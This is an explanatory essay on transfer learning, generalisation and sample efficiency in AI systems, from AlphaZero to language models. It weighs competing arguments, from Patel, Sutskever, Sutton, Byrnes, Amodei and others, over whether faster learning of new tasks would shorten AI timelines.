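# Transfer learning in AI systems and whether faster learning of new tasks would shorten AI timelines

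## What transfer, generalisation and sample efficiency mean

Transfer learning means using what a machine-learning system has learned on one task to help it do better, or learn faster, on another. It matters to AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as automating AI research or most paid work. Companies train current AI systems on far more data than any person encounters in a lifetime, and researchers disagree about how well what the systems learn carries over to tasks outside their training. If it carries over badly, developers may have to gather data for one kind of work after another, which takes time. A learning method that needed less data could shorten that process, but people disagree about how much sooner AI would then reach the milestones.

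People in this debate often use "transfer", "generalisation" and "sample efficiency" interchangeably. They are separate quantities, and the same program can score very differently on each.

### A chess program and a new board

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learns board games by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess and a neural network with random parameters (the numbers that training changes). In each game, the program used the network to guide its search through possible future moves. Training then adjusted the parameters so that the network better predicted the search's results and the game's winner. After 44 million games, the program played a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess engine, winning 28 games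 and drawing the other 72.

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Most chess games soon reach positions that no one has played before, so AlphaZero could not have won that match just by remembering positions. It generalised extremely well within chess. But every new position had the same rules and the same board, so none was "out of distribution", a phrase researchers reserve for cases that differ in kind from the training data.

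Sample efficiency means how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Here AlphaZero did badly. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would get through about 220,000, one two-hundredth of AlphaZero's total. (The whole run took only nine hours, because some 5,000 specialised chips generated games in parallel. Sample efficiency counts the games and ignores the clock.)

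The chess network cannot play Go because its inputs and outputs don't fit the game. It takes in a chess position as a stack of 119 grids of eight squares by eight and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go version takes in 17 grids of nineteen by nineteen and chooses among 362. Silver and colleagues therefore started again from random parameters for each game, and the Go network trained on another 21 million games without using anything from the chess training.

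### Measuring transfer

Transfer is the change in performance on one task that results from training on another. Let $P(n)$ be a system's performance on the target task after $n$ units of practice from scratch, and $P_S(n)$ its performance after the same practice if it has already trained on a source task $S$. The transfer from $S$ is the difference between these two learning curves, $P_S(n) - P(n)$. Transfer is positive if the difference is above zero, and a difference of zero means the earlier training had no effect. Transfer is negative if the difference is below zero, meaning the system would have done better without the earlier training.

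All of these outcomes occur in practice. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) transferred training between games with different boards by using networks that accept a board of any size and copying parameters wherever the two games' descriptions matched. They trained a network for 20 hours on one game and 20 hours on a second, then played it against a network trained for 20 hours on the second game alone. A win rate of 50% meant that the earlier training had neither helped nor hurt. For transfer between games in which players try to complete a line of pieces, many win rates were well above 50%, and no transfer did severe harm. For transfer between Hex and Diagonal Hex, which have different rules for which cells count as connected, many win rates were far below 50% even after retraining. Soemers and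 colleagues suggest that the connection rules may differ too much, or that the network may mispredict results because some versions of Diagonal Hex often end in ties and Hex never does. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) also attributes negative transfer between games to differences in their goals or best strategies.

The same team also tested networks on a second game they had not practised, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. Win rates were near 0% for most pairs of distinct games, but a network trained on Minishogi, a small form of Japanese chess, won 97% of its full Shogi games against the network trained on full Shogi. A win rate near 0% does not prove zero transfer, because the opponent had practised the game for 20 hours and an untrained network would presumably lose to it too. Training runs more slowly on a larger board, so the Shogi network had probably completed fewer rounds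 of learning in its 20 hours, which would have made it easier to beat.

Transfer can also make learning faster. Let $N(p)$ be the practice needed to reach level $p$ from scratch, and $N_S(p)$ the practice needed after training on $S$. The ratio $N(p)/N_S(p)$ measures the saving. In one experiment in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Transfer and Architectural Priors* (2018), a network that had learned one computer-generated game reached a set score on another about 50 times faster than a network starting from scratch, although it had to relearn what everything on the screen meant. A zero-shot test would not have captured most of that benefit.

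The quantity $N_S(p)$ is the marginal sample efficiency of a trained system, or how little data it needs to add one more skill, and it matters a good deal to the timelines debate. Positive transfer improves it, and so does a good prior, which is what a learner assumes about how the world is structured before it starts a task. For example, the type of network AlphaZero uses treats a local pattern the same way anywhere on the board. Silver and colleagues note that this assumption suits Go better than chess, where a pawn's options depend on its row.

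### Where a language model learns

AlphaZero learned in only one way, but a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots and coding agents, learns in three ways, each with its own sample efficiency.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model reads a very large body of text and predicts the next word, or in some designs a missing one. *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), part of Stanford's long-running AI100 study of the field, gives the example "I really enjoyed reading your", which is more likely to continue with "book" than "bicycle". The correct word is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and almost every word leads to a small correction to the parameters. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the result as broad but unspecific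 capability.

Developers then train the model further, either by fine-tuning it on thousands to millions of questions paired with good answers or by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes an attempt and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. A simulated task with such a score built in is called an RL environment. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares it to a Pokémon video game that awards points for outcomes and that the AI can replay billions of times. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story about that year's international scientific assessment of AI, improvements increasingly come from this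 further training.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that RL takes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, whereas a student might work a textbook problem once or twice. RL also requires the model to succeed at least occasionally, because without a correct attempt there is nothing to reinforce. Patel says this is why developers also buy large numbers of worked solutions from human experts.

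In-context learning happens when a model is used after training, and it does not change the model's parameters. For example, a user pastes the rules of an unfamiliar board game into the prompt, perhaps with two or three sample games, and the model plays accordingly. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes this kind of learning as already much more sample-efficient and flexible than training from scratch. However, the model does not retain what it learned in a new session without that text. Continual learning would let a model keep acquiring lasting skills after deployment without losing old ones. This is difficult because training a network on new tasks tends to erase its ability to perform earlier ones, as AI100 explains.

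Sample efficiency differs between stages of learning because each has a different starting point and different feedback. Pretraining starts from random parameters but gets a correction at almost every word. RL starts from a capable model, but an attempt thousands of words long may receive only one score. In-context learning can work from a few examples because it draws on what the earlier stages stored in the parameters. The claim that AI is "sample-inefficient" is therefore incomplete unless it names a stage.

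It also doesn't specify whether the cost is that of pretraining or the marginal cost of adding one more skill. A developer pays for pretraining once and spreads the expense over every later use of the model, but pays the marginal cost again for each new skill. An adult who picks up a card game in ten minutes has decades of learning behind her, so those ten minutes are fairly compared with the extra learning a pretrained model needs for one new skill, not with pretraining. Patel complains that models need too much of this extra learning as well. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, and in his view a pretrained model cannot. The marginal cost matters most where data coverage is missing, meaning that the training data do not contain the skill at all. Forethought's example is a collection of finished financial spreadsheets with no record of how anyone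 built them. More such spreadsheets would add data without filling that gap.

### Trained networks and learning algorithms

Asking whether a system "carries over" to a new task can mean asking how well the trained network does at that task, or how well the procedure that produced the network learns the task from scratch. AlphaZero's chess network, with its parameters unchanged, is useless at Go. But the procedure that produced it (the self-play, the search, the rule for updating parameters and the general design of the network) also produced a strong Go player, starting from fresh random parameters and using almost identical settings. After eight hours of training, that player overtook the version of DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

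Much of the dispute over timelines depends on whether a writer means transfer by a trained network or by a learning algorithm. Evidence that trained networks do poorly on unfamiliar tasks applies to particular sets of parameters, while Forethought's case for rapid automation relies on the claim that learning algorithms transfer far better. The distinction is somewhat less clear for language models, because in-context learning is a way of learning that is itself stored in trained parameters. The range of tasks it works on therefore depends on what the model was trained on.

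### Timelines and their milestones

AI timelines are unclear when the event they date is poorly defined, and the most common choice, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), has the least settled definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the competing definitions partly by whether they require that an AI can do tasks or that it can learn to do them. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This requires the ability to do tasks, so a company could in principle meet it by training on one valued task after another, however inefficient the training. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its priors and its experience. By that standard, a jump in sample efficiency is itself progress towards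 the goal, while mastering more tasks is not necessarily progress.

The automation of AI research is a narrower milestone because it concerns only one field. AI companies work in that field, so they can observe it directly and collect data on it at will. Forethought dates the milestone to "AI-human parity", the point at which an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers, if those researchers had no AI developed after 2020. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion to follow, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines as accelerating progress driven by AI improving AI algorithms, without additional hardware.

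If transfer is weak, a large economic effect could come long after AI research has been automated, because automating most work would take competence in thousands of occupations, and firms other than AI developers hold much of the relevant data. But an effect large enough to matter could also come early. Patel, who thinks current systems learn very inefficiently, still takes AI companies' revenues as a sign that training on common office tasks is enormously valuable. So the same improvement in transfer might move one of these dates by years and barely change another.

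Goldfeder and colleagues propose dropping AGI as a goal and judging AI by how fast and how widely it adapts. Their alternative goal is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They argue that the list of possible skills is endless, so no one can test them all, but one can measure how fast a system learns a new task. They prefer specialised models to a single model for everything, which they expect to do worse because tasks that compete for a network's capacity can produce negative transfer. To achieve fast adaptation, they favour learning from unlabelled data and world models, which are learned simulators that predict the results of actions, so that a system can plan or practise without acting in the real world.

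The proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues rightly puts learning at the centre, but its measure is less precise than it appears. They leave open which tasks count as useful, and they define the metric as speed. AlphaZero went from random play to beating Stockfish in four hours, which is superhuman adaptation when measured by time. But at its average rate, it played about 19 million games in those four hours. Chollet's definition, which the proposal otherwise follows closely, takes experience into account, so AlphaZero would score lower under it.

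## The view that slow learning is what holds AI back

Some researchers and commentators think current AI falls short of human workers mainly because it learns slowly. A model may know more than any employee, but they point out that it can't pick up an unfamiliar task in a few tries and still know how to do it next week. They still disagree about when AGI will arrive. The earliest of their forecasts are for the 2030s, while some think nobody can estimate the date.

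### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel has argued for this view in three essays, each on different grounds. In June 2025, he drew on his attempts to use language models in producing his podcast (Patel, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. These are short tasks that involve only text, so models should be good at them, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that the results didn't improve. His human editors got better by noticing small mistakes and learning what his audience liked. A model learned within a session, giving good suggestions after he had rewritten several bad paragraphs of a draft, but it kept none of that learning for the next session.

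Users can write better instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. When a student makes her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes notes for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No set of notes would be good enough. Agents that summarise their own work as they go have a similar problem. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement they had worked out together because its summary had left out the reason for the change.

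Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares learning in language models with learning in the brain. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that overlap little, so they don't automatically overwrite old ones. The neocortex changes gradually, much as an artificial network does in training, but language models have nothing that does the hippocampus's job.

Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away, even if companies collected more data. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a human by 2032.

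In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Patel could have put far more work into his tools, and that some of his trouble came from a lack of skill in using them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel with a more technical objection. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles RL. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree and thinks AI is improving at both. If he is right, steadily improving existing methods could produce a human-like learner. Greenblatt still put his median date for dramatic change at around 2032, close to Patel's, so accepting his objection doesn't necessarily shorten timelines.

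### What company spending reveals

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress*, turned in December from his own experience to the behaviour of AI companies. They were paying for RL environments that teach models one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. His argument, with its unstated step filled in, runs as follows:

1. A human-like learner would pick up such skills on the job, as people do, without a special training phase for each piece of software.
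2. If such a learner were close, training the skills in beforehand would be pointless.
3. AI companies are training the skills in beforehand, and they would not pay for something they knew to be pointless.
4. So a human-like learner is not close, or at least the companies don't expect one soon.
5. AGI requires such a learner, so AGI is not imminent.

The second step is the weak one. Suppose training a skill costs $c$ and earns $r$ a year until a better learner makes it obsolete. The training pays for itself if the better learner is more than $c/r$ years away. For example, a company that spends $10 million teaching a model to build spreadsheets, and earns $8 million a year from it, breaks even after 15 months. If it expected a human-like learner in three years, it would still come out $14 million ahead. Its spending therefore shows only that it doesn't expect the learner within 15 months.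 Competition makes the spending more attractive, because customers who need spreadsheets this year will buy from whichever company's model can build them.

Patel concedes part of this. He accepts that it makes sense to train models once to use common tools such as browsers, even if they could learn on the job, because otherwise each user's model would have to learn the same thing separately. That covers some of the skills he began with. He also argues that a company expecting to automate AI research soon would have no need to teach its models a consultant's PowerPoint skills. But those skills bring in revenue that pays for research. Spending on training these skills is good evidence that current models don't acquire them by themselves, but much weaker evidence about when models will.

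The same calculation supports Patel when a task is rare. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a company could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that nobody would profit from building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. Because $r$ is tiny, the training never pays unless $c$ is tiny too, which requires a learner that needs only a few examples. He thinks every job includes a great many tasks like this, which differ between people and from one day to the next. This is a better argument than the one from spending because it doesn't depend on what executives expect. How much such tasks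 delay automation depends on how much of paid work they make up, and Patel has only anecdotes about that.

Patel disagrees with those who attribute AI's limited economic effect to the time firms take to adopt any new technology. He argues that an AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read a company's files in minutes and the company could copy a model that had already proved itself. That is a good reason to expect human-level AI to spread quickly, but current models are not at that level. Slow firms and slow learning could both be holding back the adoption of these weaker models, and his comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

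### Whether progress has come from data

In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel extended the complaint from models in use to models in training. He doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient over the past few years, and thinks they have improved mainly because developers gave them better and more varied data. He counts RL as a way of making data, since the attempts that pass the automatic check become examples for the model to imitate. To illustrate how specific the data must be, he cites job advertisements from the data suppliers Mercor and Surge, including one for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files.

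Patel also argues that if training tricks or details of network design had driven progress, competitors would be further behind the leading models. Competitors can't copy those through distillation, which means training on answers collected through a leading model's public interface. Yet the research group Epoch AI had reported that models with freely downloadable parameters were only four months behind the best closed ones.

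This inference is weak. In December, Patel himself had suggested that talent poaching, rumours and reverse engineering might keep AI companies so close together, and all of these spread methods as well as data. Distillation is also weak evidence of how the leader got ahead. If a company invented a more efficient way to learn, its competitors could still train on the resulting model's answers without knowing the method. A more direct test would measure how much data successive models need to reach the same level of skill.

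Patel is more open in his June 2026 essay than in his earlier ones to what inefficient learners might achieve. He grants that inefficient training can still be very profitable, because one trained model serves billions of sessions. But he thinks some jobs, including software engineering, involve problems far from the training data every day. He is willing to bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote, largely because AI will complement their work. In December 2025 he had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI, but in June he left that question for a future essay.

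### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, also thinks the underlying problem is how models learn. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models that did well on difficult tests had little economic effect and still made silly mistakes. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

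Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second will have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set, generate more and train on all of them.

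The comparison illustrates Sutskever's claim but is not evidence for it. He also suggests that the gap between tests and work arises because developers take inspiration from public tests when they choose RL environments. Models trained that way would do better on tests than at work even if they learned fairly well. Patel pointed out in the interview that developers could respond by training on a wider range of environments or by finding a method that helps models apply more of what they learn in each environment to other tasks. Sutskever's diagnosis favours the second approach.

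He argues that the human advantage isn't just inherited. Evolution may have given people strong priors for vision and movement, which were useful to their ancestors for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He concludes that people may have a better learning algorithm, and that people prove such an algorithm is possible. He said he had ideas about how it works but couldn't discuss them publicly, so outsiders can't judge them. His company is betting on these ideas.

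Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", though he thinks companies using them could still earn enormous revenues. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a human, and becomes superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away, or roughly 2030 to 2045. He imagines such a system as something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work.

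### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, objects to separating a model's training from its use. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Patel summarizes Sutton's position as being that no amount of scaling will enable language models to learn on the job, and that a new architecture that learns as it goes will make the current approach obsolete. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes Sutton as saying that "all learning is continual" and that it is strange that the field needs a special term for it.

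His reason is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, which he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an agent in such a world can't work out the true value of every situation it meets or find the best possible way to act. It has to rely on approximations and keep revising them as it gains experience. A network that stops learning when training ends will go on making the same errors, and practice in a simulator can't remove all of them because the simulator is an approximation too.

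Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's alternative, an agent that plans with a world model. Every part of the agent keeps learning, including each parameter's own step size, which sets how far one update can move that parameter. Parameters that hold reliable knowledge could then stay almost fixed while others change quickly. In 2026 Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to pursue this approach. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas.

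The big world hypothesis is a good reason to expect that useful agents must adapt after deployment, but it doesn't show that their parameters must change continually. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, suggested in a reply to Patel that developers might fine-tune a model every week, and later every day, on data from its work. Models can also adapt in context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that this may not be enough, because in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has, whereas changing the parameters could form new ones. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he expected language models to reach AGI first and then to build successors along the lines Sutton proposes.

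### Why the same premise leads to different timelines

Yarrow Bouchard, Steven Byrnes and Patel all think current AI lacks something essential to human learning, but they draw very different conclusions about the future because they make different assumptions about what is missing. Bouchard assumes it is a set of unsolved scientific problems, Byrnes a single compact algorithm, and Patel an ability that will improve gradually. Evidence that today's models learn slowly is compatible with all three assumptions.

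Bouchard, in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems: data efficiency, generalisation, continual learning, learning from video, planning tasks within tasks, and reliability. Since nobody knows how to solve them, Bouchard considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years and declines to guess whether it is 30 or 120 years away. Bouchard also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six. One commenter objected that OpenAI's model o3 had matched humans on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle before settling on an answer, but the commenter doubted that GPT-3 could have succeeded with a trillion. The claim of no progress is therefore too strong. If breakthroughs in basic science are as unpredictable as Bouchard says, it is also hard to be confident that none will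 come in the next ten years.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, agrees that language models will never become AGI, but finds this alarming. He believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't yet found. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, and people with that one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. An AI with such an algorithm would not need anyone to gather data for each new job. Byrnes says that to get a language model to run a restaurant, developers would collect emails from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for practice. No human owner has ever done either, and the AI he describes would also work out how to run the restaurant without either.

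Byrnes thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. He guesses that training it would take a single gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in essentially every field, within two years of the new approach first doing anything clearly relevant to AGI. He thinks getting from that point to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research. He compares this with AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but little more to go far beyond it.

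The brain proves that a very efficient learner is possible, but not that people will find one soon. As a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out, neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm, and the success of language models is the main reason anyone expects AGI soon. Another commenter replied that researchers can now afford many more experiments, since a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000. The second commenter still didn't think such considerations alone justified more than about a 25% chance within ten years.

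Byrnes's fast timeline also requires the new learner to run on little computation. A system could learn from a handful of examples and still need enormous computation to process each one. Greenblatt makes this point in his reply to Patel. He estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, while the training runs he expected soon would use $10^{27}$. If a machine matched human sample efficiency and used only as much computation as the brain, developers could immediately give it over 3,000 lifetimes' worth of computation, and he thinks it would be vastly superhuman. If each example took far more computation, progress would be slower.

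Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since 2020, when it was already powerful in GPT-3. He expects a company to release a limited version before long and others to copy it, though human-level performance may take another 5 to 10 years. He expects rapid change after that because copies of a model, unlike people, could pool what they learn. One model would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once, and Patel thinks it might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms. He does expect diminishing returns, since the millionth AI consultant would rarely encounter anything the others had missed.

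In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander tries to estimate the odds of the missing discovery using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $A$ years will probably last about $A$ more. His figures fit the formula $P(\text{wait} > t) = A/(A+t)$. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, was nine years old when he wrote, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Counting from the start of modern deep learning, sixteen years before he wrote, gives a 25% chance within about five years. By the same formula, the chance within ten years is 53% for an advance as big as the transformer and 38% for one as big as deep learning, which is hard to reconcile with Bouchard's "very unlikely". But the formula ignores how difficult the problem is, and its result depends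 on how large an advance the missing learner requires, which Bouchard and Byrnes disagree about. Counting from 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering, would give a 25% chance within eight months.

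## The view that broad training makes fast learning unnecessary

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that models need far more data than people do. He calls this a "genuine puzzle" but guesses that it doesn't matter. He explained why in *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said that a model trained on a wide enough range of tasks will handle tasks it wasn't trained on, and that it can learn the details of a particular job from its prompt. He gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that this would take only one to three years.

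### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

In 2017 Amodei wrote a document arguing that clever methods matter much less than a few basic ingredients, including the amount of computation, the amount and breadth of data, and an objective that a model can keep improving at as training grows. He thinks early language models support this. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on what he recalls as about a billion words of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did little to improve its predictions of other kinds of text. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which covered a far wider range of subjects. GPT-2 could do tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression.

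He believes RL training is now broadening in the same way. Developers began with mathematics competitions, went on to programming and are now adding many other kinds of task. He says performance on each kind rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time produces roughly the same gain. He expects models to generalise more widely as the range of tasks grows, as they did when OpenAI switched from training on fiction to training on text from the web.

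This is also how Amodei answers Patel's question from December 2025 about why companies pay for RL environments that teach Excel if a human-like learner is close. He says Anthropic builds environments to give the model enough variety to generalise, not to cover each skill, just as OpenAI didn't choose web pages to teach house pricing. If he is right, heavy spending on environments isn't evidence that companies expect models to remain slow learners.

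However, the comparison with GPT-2 is a prediction about RL, and the curves Amodei cites don't test it. They show models improving at the kind of task they practise, such as contest mathematics. Testing the prediction would require plotting performance on unpractised tasks against the variety of the training, and Patel pointed out that there is no publicly known scaling law for RL of any kind. Amodei did say that models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no figures. His remaining doubt is about tasks without checkable answers, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

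### How wasteful training can pay

Educating a person produces one worker, but a developer can run any number of copies of a trained model. If a model needs $k$ times as much practice as a person to learn a job, and its copies then do the work of $n$ people, the practice per worker is $k/n$ times what a person needs. Patel's rough figure for $k$ in current training is a million. At that figure, if the copies replace ten million workers, the model has used a tenth as much practice per worker as people would have.

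Patel accepts this argument. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines a person who has to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because the reading would take far longer than a working life and the person could then work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model this way because it can process the repositories in parallel and then run many copies of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that human training is expensive too. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency, and the next doctor has to start from the beginning.

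Amortisation works best for common tasks, which are also the easiest to train for. If thousands of firms do the same task, developers can find people to demonstrate it and customers to pay for it. Once the task is in the training data, the model no longer has to generalise far to do it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes companies building imitations of Slack, Gmail and Salesforce for models to practise in. These can also be combined, so that a model in the middle of writing code receives a Slack message asking for a different feature.

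Patel argued in 2025 that computer use would improve slowly because a model might work for two hours on a tax return before anyone could tell whether it was right. Zvi replied that a tax return breaks down into small tasks that come up often and are easy to check, so developers can train on those separately. He would bet on AI doing such work before 2028, the date by which Patel gave it even odds. But a model would have to do the small tasks extremely reliably. If a return takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without an error only 13% of the time, assuming it never catches its own mistakes. At 99.99% per step, it would succeed 98% of the time. Computer use has improved quickly, however. By Amodei's recollection, scores on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, rose from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months.

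### Practice on the scale of the web

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made a similar argument in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, eight months before Amodei's interview. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments and so stands to gain if AI developers agree. Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a model and then fine-tuned it for each task. GPT-3 could often do better by learning in context from a few examples (few-shot learning). Barnett and colleagues think RL is still at the pre-GPT-3 stage, where narrow training produces brittle skills. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt to an entirely new task after a few examples.

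Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice this would involve. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person working without a break would finish them in about six years. That stage of training used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. An RL budget as large as a leading model's pretraining budget would be about a thousand times bigger, so if the model made as many attempts at each problem as R1 did, it would need roughly 6,000 years' worth of tasks. They round this up to 10,000 years, about as much work as went into Windows Server 2008. The estimate covers only how much practice such a budget would use up, and doesn't show that few-shot ability would appear at that point.

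It is also unclear where so many tasks would come from. OpenAI collected text that people had already put on the web, but the web didn't contain thousands of years' worth of practice tasks with automatic scores. Barnett and colleagues propose making the tasks from existing software. In what they call replication training, a model writes its own version of a program from a detailed specification and passes if that version behaves exactly like the original. This would reward careful reading, persistence and noticing one's own mistakes. They concede that good tests are hard to write and that programmers seldom copy software exactly. They also doubt that a model trained this way would be good at management or at planning outside software, so they don't expect the method to automate all work.

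In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from late June 2026, Patel argues that current RL needs both an automatic check and a task that a model can repeat thousands of times from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, but if it sent a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, Amazon would block them. Developers can use imitation websites instead, and Patel expects AI to get good enough at programming to build them cheaply. He sees no such solution for winning a court case, running an election campaign or building a company. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun an election campaign with one decision changed to find out which decision mattered. Amodei's view holds for work like this only if the persistence and judgement that models learn in simulated tasks carry over to it.

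Small experiments since 2025 suggest that variety in training helps. *RLVE* (2025) found that models trained on larger collections of environments did better on 50 environments kept out of training. *EnvFactory* (2026) found the same for unfamiliar software tools as it went from 50 training environments to 75 and then 85. It interprets the smaller gain at the last step as a sign of diminishing returns, but that step added only 10 environments, while the previous step added 25. Surge AI, which sells training data, reports that training on office tasks raised a model's score by 17.3 percentage points on new tasks of the same kind and by 3.5 to 9.6 points on three other tests.

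These results fit Amodei's prediction, but 85 environments are far fewer than thousands. The kind of variety developers add also matters. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "environment scaling" for three different things: collecting more attempts at a fixed set of tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. It says the performance of today's agents often collapses when the rules change. To give RL the kind of breadth that the web gave GPT-2, developers would need to build worlds with new rules.

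### Reading instead of learning on the job

Even very broad training wouldn't tell a model how a particular firm works. Amodei thinks the model can learn much of this from its context, the text available to it during a session. A context of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) would take a person days or weeks to read, and he says learning from it is like human learning on the job, but somewhat weaker and shorter-term. His main evidence comes from programming, where he says some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code themselves and few users complain that the company's coding agent is unfamiliar with their code.

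Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code itself records most of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei replied that this supports his own point, since a new employee might take six months to understand what the model reads in one session. Together, these points suggest that long contexts will replace on-the-job learning where people have written down what matters. Patel cited his video editor's job as one where they haven't, since the editor has learned Patel's tastes over many months. Amodei expects an AI to do that job by studying past edits and audience reactions and asking Patel and his staff questions.

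Whether six months of experience fits into a context depends on whether it is recorded as words or as video. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Six months at work, or about 1,000 hours, would then come to two million words, which would fill two or three contexts of a million tokens. Some models, including Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.5-Plus, already have contexts that long. But Patel estimates that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so video of the same six months would take up about a billion.

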